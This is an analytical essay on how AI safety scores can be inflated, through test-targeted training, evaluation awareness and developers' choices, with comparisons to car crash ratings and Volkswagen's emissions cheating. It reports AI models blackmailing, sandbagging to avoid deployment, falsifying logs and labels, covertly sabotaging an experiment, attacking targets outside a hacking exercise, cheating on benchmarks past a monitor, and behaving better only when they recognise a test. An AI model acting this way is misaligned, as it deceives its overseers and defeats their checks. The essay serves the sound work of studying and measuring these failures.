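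A very different set of training data worked better. It consists of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight and asks for advice. The AI gives a thoughtful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the original test about as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also did better on an older version of the wider audit.

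Two models could therefore have the same near-perfect score on the blackmail tests even if one behaved better in general. An outsider who saw only the scores could not tell which, but the developer could, because it knew what it had trained on.

The difference between training on reasons and training on actions does not fully explain which training carried over to the audit. The test-like transcripts that brought the rate down to 1% also gave reasons, but they did not help much on the audit. The advice conversations differed from those transcripts in that they concentrated on explaining what to do and looked nothing like the test. The quality of the explanations also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate on the original test was 19% instead of 1%.

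Other results support the view that broader teaching generalizes. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training on good behaviour can still end up with different values if they were first trained on different explanatory documents.

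Anthropic also trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. The two models differed in many other ways, so this training may not explain the gap. Even so, anyone who judged Sonnet 4.5 by its blackmail score would have thought it safer than it was.

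The findings come from one company, Anthropic, which tested its own models with its own audit, and the researchers warn that the audit covers a limited set of failures. Anthropic had little to gain by publicising the weakness of its early fix, which makes that part of the evidence more credible.

For a developer that mainly wants a good score, the most encouraging result is that the method whose gains carried over beyond the test used 28 times less training data than the one whose gains didn't. Real improvement will not always take less data than gaming, but it did here, at least once the researchers had worked out how to write the data.

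### Tuning on several tests at once

Tuning on public safety tests looks much better in another experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 do the tuning. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open-weight models and used the scores to decide what to try next.

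For each kind of failure, an agent tuned its method on three to five benchmarks. It knew their names but never saw the questions, and a monitor rejected any method that used the benchmarks' data. The researchers measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 60%. One that closes 90% on two benchmarks and 1% on the third scores only about 20%, so an agent can't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmarks.

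For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out test that no agent had tuned on. For power seeking and privacy, that test was another part of a benchmark the agents had tuned on. Those two results are less convincing than the other eight, because gains spread easily to unseen questions from the same test. Among the other eight, for example, the held-out test for hidden instructions planted in a document involved tool use, which the tuning benchmarks lacked.

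The share of the gain that carried over varied widely. The researchers also ran audits in which another AI model invented new scenarios and graded the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest. The best method for resisting planted instructions lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, closing about 86% of the gap to 1. The best method for deception lowered it from 7.5 to 5.7, closing only about 28% of the gap, although it had closed 82% on the benchmarks. The two percentages for deception are not strictly comparable, because grading the worst behaviour is a harsher test, but anyone relying on the benchmark result would have badly overestimated the improvement.

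In the audit for planted instructions, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking achieved 6.2 points of improvement, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the middle method did as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and do not claim that gains level off toward the top of the ranking. If gains do level off, a developer with a middling benchmark score may have a model about as safe as the leader's.

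### What happens with only one test

Chen and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a single benchmark, and this time almost none of the improvement carried over to other tests. Tuning only on one test of planted instructions closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

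The result was similar for jailbreaks. Three teams each tuned on a different refusal benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. Each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on the three benchmarks the team had not used.

This makes the study easier to reconcile with Anthropic's. Training toward a single kind of test failed in both, and Chen and colleagues succeeded when they required progress on several kinds of test at once. Their standard for success was also easier to meet, because their held-out tests and audits covered the same kind of failure that the agents had worked on, while Anthropic's audit covered many kinds of misbehaviour. A model that stops deceiving people in new situations has improved, but it may still do other harmful things.

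Refusing more was also an easy way to score well on a single benchmark. The researchers used a check to reject methods that made a model decline too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, one of the refusal benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap and the accepted ones 29%. One rejected method produced a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%. Without the check, nearly useless models would have done better in the agents' ranking.

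Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that well-known safety datasets rely heavily on telltale words and near-duplicate requests, and that models' refusals depend largely on that wording. A developer that trains toward such a dataset may therefore teach its model to recognise the test's vocabulary more than the harm. The model would score well but remain unreliable when harmful requests are worded differently.

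Chen and colleagues identified 39 cases, among 1,601 methods, in which the agents cheated without being told to. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, which is the selective reporting described for Arena variants. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. But as developers hand more safety work to AI agents, a company could end up with gamed scores even if nobody there decided to cheat.

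### When a higher score means a safer model

Training toward a test makes a model safer if the test contains the problems the model will meet in use. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, think it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak. Real attackers use the known types of attack in FAR.AI's toolkit, so a developer that trained its model to resist all of them would protect its users until attackers found new ones, even if it did so only to climb the leaderboard.

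Researchers use blackmail scenarios because a model that resorts to blackmail in them may do other harmful things elsewhere. Hardly anyone worries that a model will encounter the exact emails from the test at work. Training the model not to blackmail in these scenarios removes the warning sign, but may leave the tendency to cause harm in other situations.

The results of Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of λ, the fraction of each added point that reflects real improvement. Tuning on one test of planted instructions produced a gain of 70.9% on that test and an average change of about −5% on the two unseen tests, so λ was about −0.07. Tuning on several deception benchmarks produced a gain of 82% on the benchmarks and 28% on the audit, so λ was about 0.34. Under the simplified model of score and stake, at a stake of 2, true safety would account for about 10% of the variation in scores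 if every developer tuned as in the first case, and about 76% if they all tuned as in the second. These figures come from two kinds of failure in small models, so the real values could be quite different. But the gap between the two cases is large, and readers can't tell from a published score how many tests the developer tuned on.

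## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better in it than it would with real users, its score can rise without the model becoming safer. This can happen even if nobody trained the model toward the test or picked a favourable version. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

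### How conduct in tests and in use comes apart

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that always behaves well will get full marks on the safety tasks, but so will one that behaves well only when someone seems to be grading it. Every training task has a grader, so developers cannot tell the two models apart by their scores.

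Models start learning to recognise tests before any safety training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found signs of this ability even in base models. In one family, the signs grew stronger when the developer trained the model on example answers, and stayed about the same after that.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI looked back at the training of its o3 model and found something similar. During a stage that taught only capabilities and included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's explanation is that thinking about how a task will be graded helps a model score well on many kinds of task.

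A simple formula shows what this can do to a score. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the others. Then

measured misbehaviour = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the test runs it recognises as tests (m₁) and 20% of those it doesn't (m₀). If it recognises 20% of test runs, its measured rate is 16.4%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80% of test runs, its measured rate is 5.6%. The published figure falls by two thirds, but real users in similar situations would still see misbehaviour about 20% of the time from either model.

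### Three ways to measure awareness

The most direct way to test whether a model recognises tests is to show it some conversations and ask which of them are tests. But the question raises the possibility of a test, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have thought of it unprompted. A model may also go by the format, such as a multiple-choice layout, without understanding what a test is for. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, treats reactions to format and genuine awareness as separate questions. It argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless the claim specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

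Testers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Usually another AI model reads it and flags any mention of a test. This method misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and it can miss unusual wording. In o3's reasoning, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly came to mean whoever might be checking the work, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice.

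This method is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

The third method uses the model's internal signals. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these signals and predicts whether the model's input is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the best probe for each model scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes can find awareness that never appears in a model's output, but they show only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers use steering, which means strengthening or weakening the signal while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

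Steering may only partly suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, or may also change something else, such as its general willingness to follow instructions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance with harmful requests to reasoning that treats the request as a test of ability. A model has a reason to help if it suspects a test of its skill, even though suspecting a test of its ethics would give it a reason to refuse. Suppressing both suspicions at once could therefore leave the average score unchanged, because the two effects could cancel out.

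### The 2025 study and its sequel

In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly underperforming or lying about their work. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore have occurred only because the models recognised the tests.

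Researchers can check whether recognising a test causes a model to behave well by editing the model's reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which deleting the passages about being tested increased covert behaviour, and inserting such passages from other transcripts reduced it. Awareness therefore caused some of the good behaviour, but the speaker did not know why the effect was only partial. Deleting the visible passages may have left the model just as aware as before.

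OpenAI's 2026 study compared o3 near the end of its capability training with the version it released. It counted "metagaming", a broader category than test recognition that includes any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the two versions, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing about graders.

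Metagaming can also rise alongside misbehaviour. In another test, the model learned that a high score would stop its developer from deploying it. Between the same two versions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### How much of GPT-6 Astra's gain is real

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the most useful figures for telling a safety gain apart from awareness of being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%.

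Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness, so there is no sign that voiced awareness produced the reduction. The difference between 53% and 57% is too small to interpret, because there were only 107 flags in total and the true overall reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

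A worst-case calculation supports the same conclusion. In about 5,200 tasks, Astra voiced awareness that it was being tested. If it had misbehaved in those tasks at Sol's average rate of 0.135%, it would have received about 7 flags. Adding these to its total gives 41, which is still 44% fewer than Sol's 73. This assumes that the tasks Astra recognised as tests were no more tempting than the rest.

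Neither calculation covers awareness that Astra did not put into words. The simulation was fairly realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given a real and a simulated version of a task and had to pick the real one, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. But Astra is more capable than Sol and may detect flaws that Sol misses.

Apollo's results for Astra are harder to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100 (36%). Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Even if Astra voiced awareness in about half of the labelling runs and falsified labels only in the others, its rate in those others would be only about 0.34%, so voiced awareness cannot explain why its rate is so much lower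 than Sol's.

Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had tested it for only three days. That seems right as a judgment of how Astra would behave in general, because a model that says it suspects a test in half of its runs probably suspects one in many of the others without saying so.

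### The newest models

OpenAI's next model appears to recognise tests even more often. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar results on most alignment tests. Those similar results are less reassuring if awareness improves behaviour. In the earlier example, a model that recognised 80% of tests had a measured misbehaviour rate of 5.6%. If its successor recognises 90% and has the same measured rate, with m₁ still at 2%, its misbehaviour rate in unrecognised situations must have risen from 20% to 38%.

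Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 uses both internal signals and transcripts to assess test awareness. An AI judge rates each automated-audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more means that test awareness seems to have shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can work out how far to discount the model's good results.

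An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how much recognising a test might change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

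The added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave, and the test used only one task, chosen because it had given a telling result before. peralice calls the work very tentative, but other observations in the post fit the same explanation. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it still cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had accidental flaws. To peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and to be better mainly at leaving recognisable traps alone. A safety score based on such traps would show a large improvement that most users would never notice.

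### Evidence that awareness matters less, or works in reverse

Other tests have found smaller effects. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested far more often than earlier models did, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal signals. But it found that this awareness had "only modest behavioral effects".

The size of the effect may depend on what a test measures. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when Anthropic weakened signals linked to recognising tests and monitoring, the model became more willing to help with misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. If other models behave the same way, recognising tests will inflate refusal rates more than honesty scores, and most public safety scoreboards rely heavily on refusals.

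Some models misbehave even when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory running an experiment that the model had objected to. It said it suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to tell whether suspicion changed the rate of sabotage, but it clearly didn't prevent it. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and took covert actions anyway.

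A model can even behave worse when it believes a situation is simulated, because nobody seems likely to get hurt. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network that appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell whether this was why it attacked outside targets. If it was, the test made Astra look more dangerous than it would be on a real network.

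A model that misbehaved only when it believed it was in a simulation could still do real harm, because models can be wrong about what is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

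### When the developer becomes responsible

This kind of inflation starts as an accident, much like unknowingly training on a leaked test. In Astra's system card, OpenAI similarly suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its graders like tests the model saw in training. A developer that doesn't know about the effect isn't gaming anything, but the large developers now know about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

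Developers are also much better placed than outsiders to investigate how test awareness affects a score, and if they don't measure this, probably nobody will. Steering a closed model requires access to its internals, and even reading its reasoning requires permission. Apollo couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

A developer is most clearly responsible when it knows its model often recognises a particular test, has evidence that this improves the result, and publishes the score without mentioning either. It is then knowingly taking credit for a higher score than the model's conduct justifies, which is gaming even though nobody trained the model toward the test.

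OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported that on a new honeypot test it went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paragraph with those figures doesn't mention evaluation awareness. The system card does, and it includes Apollo's unflattering conclusion. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings to say that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI therefore disclosed the problem in a long technical document, but customers who read only the announcement saw the 0% without the caveat.

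A developer can also decline to use a score it doesn't trust. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios and two similar sets, because the model so often said it was being tested. The omitted results might have been flattering.

A developer is harder to judge when it reports that its model often recognises tests but not how this affects the model's behaviour, which is cheema's complaint about Anthropic. This is a real gap, but a rival that never measured awareness would have nothing to report and might look better as a result. Marking a developer down for a high awareness rate also gives it a reason to train the model to stop mentioning tests. OpenAI warns that training against what a model writes in its reasoning may only make the model better at avoiding detection. The published awareness rate would then fall, but the safety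 scores could be as inflated as before.

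## Whether developers would game safety scores as some gamed capability rankings

A developer has several ways to raise a safety score without making its models much safer. Whether it would use them depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If it cared only about money, it would game a score whenever

V > C + p × L

Here V is what the higher score is worth to the developer, C is the resources the gaming takes, p is the chance that someone finds out, and L is what the developer would then lose. V is probably smaller for a safety score than for a leading capability ranking, but C and p are probably smaller too.

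### What a higher safety score is worth

Buyers care about capability rankings because a more capable model does more of their work. Safety is worth less to most of them. A bank or a hospital may want to see safety results before it signs a contract, but it is unclear how many buyers consult public scores. Buyers also dislike models that refuse harmless requests, so a developer that makes its model stricter to raise its safety score may lose sales. The most profitable model would be strict during tests and relaxed in ordinary use, which gives developers a reason to game safety scores.

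Safety researchers choosing an employer probably care about its reputation, but they can ask people who work there. Insurers have more use for a safety score, because they must price the risk that a customer's AI system causes harm. It is unclear whether either group relies on public safety scores yet.

US regulators do not require any particular score. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, makes large developers publish a safety framework but lets them choose their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice asks AI developers to define "measurable" tiers of risk. Rules like these make measurements more important but don't specify which ones developers should use.

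Developers already act as if safety scores help to sell models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised the model's perfect result on a honeypot test. xAI, whose model cards now carry the name SpaceXAI, compares its safety scores with competitors'. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that Grok 4.6 complies with 6.9% of hacking requests that are harmful or could serve attackers as well as defenders, versus 22.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

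SpaceXAI wrote that test, HackerBench, so it also decided which requests a model should refuse. FAR.AI's attacks in July gave the opposite ranking. Grok 4.5, which complied with 7.8% of the HackerBench requests, was far cheaper to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ in many ways, and both results may be accurate. But a developer that can choose the test has a good chance of finding one where its model leads.

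### xAI's honesty limit

Some developers have even made a model's release depend on its score. In December 2025, METR compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that xAI and a smaller company, Magic, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for release in the framework it published on 30 December. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test that Ren and colleagues introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025).

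MASK is designed to separate lying from being wrong. The tester first gives the model a reason to lie and records its answer, then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. If the model's beliefs are consistent and its first answer contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie. In early results, models lied in 20% to 60% of cases, so xAI's limit was not demanding.

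One xAI model exceeded the limit anyway. According to a critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an earlier version of the framework had the same limit, and a week after publishing that version xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time. xAI published the figure and argued that the model was less capable of causing harm than Grok 4 and that most people would use it only for programming.

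xAI's later models scored better on MASK. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) used the set of 1,000 MASK questions and said that xAI had trained the model to be honest. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gave a dishonesty rate of 27%, compared with 43% for Grok 4, on what it called a modified version of MASK. xAI had penalised deception during training, partly in settings designed to provoke it. The system card suggested that the model might also be more honest because it followed instructions better.

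xAI (2026) published a new framework on 30 June that names no test and gives no numerical limit. The company still measures honesty, but in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* it treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.5's rate was 0.67%, on a version called MASK-Rectified that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

The new grading sensibly avoids counting role-play as dishonesty, since an actor who speaks false lines is not lying. But it makes the 0.67% impossible to compare with the earlier 27%. Suppose a model gives 27 dishonest answers in every 100, and 26 of them are obvious role-play. The new grading would lower its rate to 1% without any change in the model. Better training could also explain much of the fall. SpaceXAI could have shown how much of the fall came from the new grading by grading the same answers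 both ways, but the card gives only the new figure.

This is the closest example so far of a developer gaming a public safety score, but it is not a clear case, because SpaceXAI disclosed the change, renamed the test and no longer had a published limit to meet. The evidence so far documents no developer deliberately gaming a public safety score, which is only mildly reassuring because most of the scoreboards are a few months old.

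xAI's record also suggests that developers often have easier options than gaming. A developer can publish nothing, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It can release a model that fails its limit and explain why the failure doesn't matter, or it can drop the limit. The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model is below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, but outsiders cannot check this because the published framework doesn't give the thresholds. Gaming becomes more attractive when customers or the law rule out these options.

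### What gaming costs, and who would notice

Gaming a safety score is often easier than gaming a capability score. A model usually has to solve more problems to score higher on a capability test, but it can raise its refusal rate just by declining more requests, as the overcautious models in Chen and colleagues' experiment did.

Honesty scores are also easy to raise. A summary of *The MASK Benchmark* reports that telling models to "always be honest" raised their honesty by about 12%. This is a real improvement if the developer gives the same instruction to the model its customers use, as xAI's December framework described, but it is gaming if the instruction is present only during the test.

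Users noticed within days that Meta had used a separate version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard, because the released model wrote so differently. They would be much slower to notice a gamed safety score, since few of them ask for help with chemical weapons. A tester with fresh questions could fairly easily find a gap between the published score and the model's behavior. Proving that the developer created the gap on purpose would be much harder, because accidental leaks of test questions and evaluation awareness can also produce it.

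If customers learned that a developer had gamed its safety score, the damage to its reputation would depend on what the developer is known for. A company that sells itself on safety would lose the most, although it also has the most to gain from a high score.

### Legal penalties

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

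The law covers only some safety scores. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One of those kinds is expert-level help with a chemical weapon, so gaming a model's refusal rate on chemical weapons requests might break the law. Gaming an honesty score probably would not, unless the developer had made the test part of its framework, as xAI once did with MASK.

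SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because breaking a 50% limit is easier to prove than failing to keep risk "acceptable". xAI kept its MASK limit in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and dropped it six months later, though the timing doesn't show why. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't stop it from weakening the framework.

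The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the California State Assembly. For the companies the law applies to, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

Suppose that gaming a score costs a developer $500,000 and brings in $5 million of extra sales. Gaming would still be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught and had to pay a single $1 million fine. If the chance of detection is 10%, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $45 million to make gaming unprofitable. Only lost customers or penalties under other laws could plausibly cost that much.

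General consumer law covers more kinds of claim. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices on any subject, and California has similar laws. Advertising a safety score could break these laws if the score misled customers about something that affected their choice. But a gamed score is usually an accurate test result, so a regulator would have to show that it misled customers anyway.

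### Developers that published bad results

Some developers have acted on bad results or published them when they could have avoided doing so. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. A company that cared only about appearances could have released the model and published whichever results looked best.

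OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its system card contains several unflattering findings. As Mowshowitz reports, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had changed which high-risk requests the model refuses after noticing that it had become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that the model meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz gives the company credit for admitting this.

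SpaceXAI also published some unfavorable results. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the rate of dishonest answers on MASK-Rectified rose from 0.67% to 1.90%, and compliance on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. A company that was gaming every score would be unlikely to have published these increases. However, compliance on SpaceXAI's own set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. Tuning the model mainly against the company's own attacks might produce this pattern, but the two tests may also contain different kinds of attack.

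These examples are evidence against the idea that developers will game any score they can. They are weaker evidence about public scoreboards, because a developer needs accurate internal tests to make its own decisions but could still game the scores it shows outsiders. Publication is also not entirely voluntary, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

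### Cars that were strong on one side

AI safety scoreboards are too new to show what developers do after years of pressure, but carmakers have faced public safety ratings for much longer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, crash-tests and rates cars. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those had earned a good rating.

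For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers repeated the driver-side test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure was pushed in up to 13 inches further than in the driver-side test, and its door came open.

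With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and Nissan Rogue looked different on the driver and passenger sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver side. The other three SUVs had fairly similar structures on both sides.

An older crash test suggests that the rating caused much of this difference. In that test, 40% of the car's width takes the impact. Countries where the driver sits on the right run it on the other side, so a car sold around the world has to do well on both sides. When IIHS ran it on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both cars did well. The RAV4 therefore protected passengers well in the kind of crash that other countries test on that side, but poorly in the kind that nobody tested there.

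The carmakers had not deceived anyone. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car on the road has a driver. The rating accurately reflected how well a car protected its driver, and was misleading only to people who assumed it covered the passenger too.

IIHS then began to rate the passenger side, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned good ratings, according to The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications*. Those cars were a different type of vehicle from the ones tested earlier, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But by 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

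Protection in the back seat had also fallen behind protection in the front, where carmakers had put most of the airbags and advanced seat belts. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* reports that in vehicles from model year 2007 onward, people wearing seat belts in the back have a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those wearing them in the front. IIHS responded with the first US frontal crash test to include a dummy in the back seat.

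### Lives saved by the same ratings

The driver-side rating also made cars safer in real crashes. When the programme began, only about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Researchers later compared the ratings with the share of drivers who died in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020.

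Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle, and the number of vehicles in the crash. An acceptable rating was associated with an 11% lower risk than a poor one, so going from acceptable to good may have added little. The 5% reduction for marginal ratings was not statistically significant.

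IIHS was evaluating its own test, and good-rated cars may have had other safety features that the study did not adjust for. But the crash records did not identify the type of crash the test imitates, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash, and the benefit in the relevant crashes is probably larger than 12%. Carmakers designed for the test, and their cars still became safer for drivers.

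### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen deliberately cheated on its diesel cars' emissions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, company engineers began in 2006 to design an engine for stricter US pollution limits. They decided to cheat because they realised that they could not meet the limit on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough customers.

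US regulators tested cars on rollers, using driving patterns they had published. Volkswagen's software detected those patterns and ran the emissions controls properly during the test. On the road it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In 2014 the engineers added a check of the steering wheel's angle to help the software detect a test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* calls this kind of software a "defeat device". Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with it in the United States.

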